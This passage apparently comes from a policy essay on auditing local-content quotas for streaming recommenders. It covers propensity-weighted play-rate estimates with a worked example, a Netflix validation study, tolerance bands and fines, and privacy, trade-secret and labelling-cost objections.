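$$\text{estimated play rate} = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, r_i / p_i}{\sum_i m_i / p_i}$$

Here *m<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the other ranking would have made the same choice on occasion *i* and 0 otherwise, *r<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the user played the work and 0 otherwise, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the logged probability of the choice.

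Suppose a service chooses which song to rank first for 1,000 folk fans and 1,000 other users. It shows a local song in first place to each folk fan with a probability of 0.5 and to each of the others with a probability of 0.1. The folk fans see it 500 times and play it 100 times, while the others see it 100 times and play it twice. The overall play rate is 102 out of 600, or 17%. But if the service always put the song first, half of its audience would be people who rarely play it. Dividing each group's views and plays by its probability corrects for this and gives 220 plays out of 2,000, or 11%. An auditor without the probabilities would overestimate this corrected rate by about half.

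*Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix uses this approach. Netflix estimates how much engagement it would lose if it removed a title or a row from the home page and the recommender chose a replacement. For rows, the paper compares the estimates with the results of 11 experiments in which Netflix removed rows. The estimates accounted for about 82% of the variation in the results, which is good evidence that the method works for small changes. The estimates would be less reliable for a quota, because it would change many lists at once and eventually the training data.

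The method also fails for works that had no chance of appearing, and it is unstable for works that had very little chance. Guo and colleagues set a minimum probability of 0.0001 in their calculations and require at least 100 observations for each row. A service that always shows the highest-scoring works would have to add some randomness, perhaps to a small share of its lists, before an auditor could use the method.

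### Shortfalls and penalties

Labels change and systems fail, so a law could allow a small tolerance band below the quota. With a 30% quota and a band of one percentage point, a service at 29.4% would have to make up the shortfall later, and a service at 28% would face a penalty. If services didn't have to make up shortfalls within the band, they could aim for 29% every time.

It is best to calculate the shortfall in units of exposure, because a service's traffic changes. Under a 30% quota, if local works get 29% of 1,000 million units in one quarter, the service falls short by 10 million. If total exposure rises to 1,200 million in the next quarter, local works need 370 million, or 30.8%, to meet the quota and make up the shortfall. The law should also limit how much of the shortfall a service can carry over.

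The regulator has to be more cautious if it relies on a sample. An estimate of 29.2% with a margin of error of one percentage point doesn't prove that the service missed a 30% quota, but it is a good reason to inspect the logs.

A fine discourages violations only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain from violating. If a shortfall saves a service $50,000 and audits detect one shortfall in four, the fine has to exceed $200,000. The law also needs a penalty for missing records, or a service could avoid a fine by losing its logs. For example, the law could treat any unexplained gap in the records as time with no local exposure.

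### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

Companies treat their ranking systems as trade secrets. The exposure share reveals little about how a system works, and a regulator can calculate it without seeing the model. Logged probabilities are more sensitive, because a competitor could use them to learn how the service ranks its catalogue. An independent auditor could analyse them on the company's own computers and give the regulator only the results. The company would still have to trust the auditor, as it already trusts the auditors of its financial accounts.

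Privacy is a stronger objection, since viewing histories can reveal someone's religion, politics or sexual orientation. A regulator can check an aggregate quota without individual histories. For a per-user quota, the service could report how many users had a local share below 10%, between 10% and 20%, and so on, and an independent auditor could check a sample of the records on site. Donated data can also be fairly private. In the study by van Es and colleagues, software extracted the relevant data on participants' own devices, and participants could review the data before deciding whether to send it.

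Companies also object to the burden of supplying detailed data. Keeping logs should add little cost for a service that already trains on them, but labels and audits could add more. Escher and colleagues paid students nine cents to label a video by language. Two students labelled each of the 10,741 videos, which cost about $1,900, plus a little for settling disagreements. Finding out who wrote a song takes longer than recognising its language, so labels for a nationality quota would cost more. A small service could limit the cost by reporting on a random sample of about 1,750 users and labelling only the works they saw.
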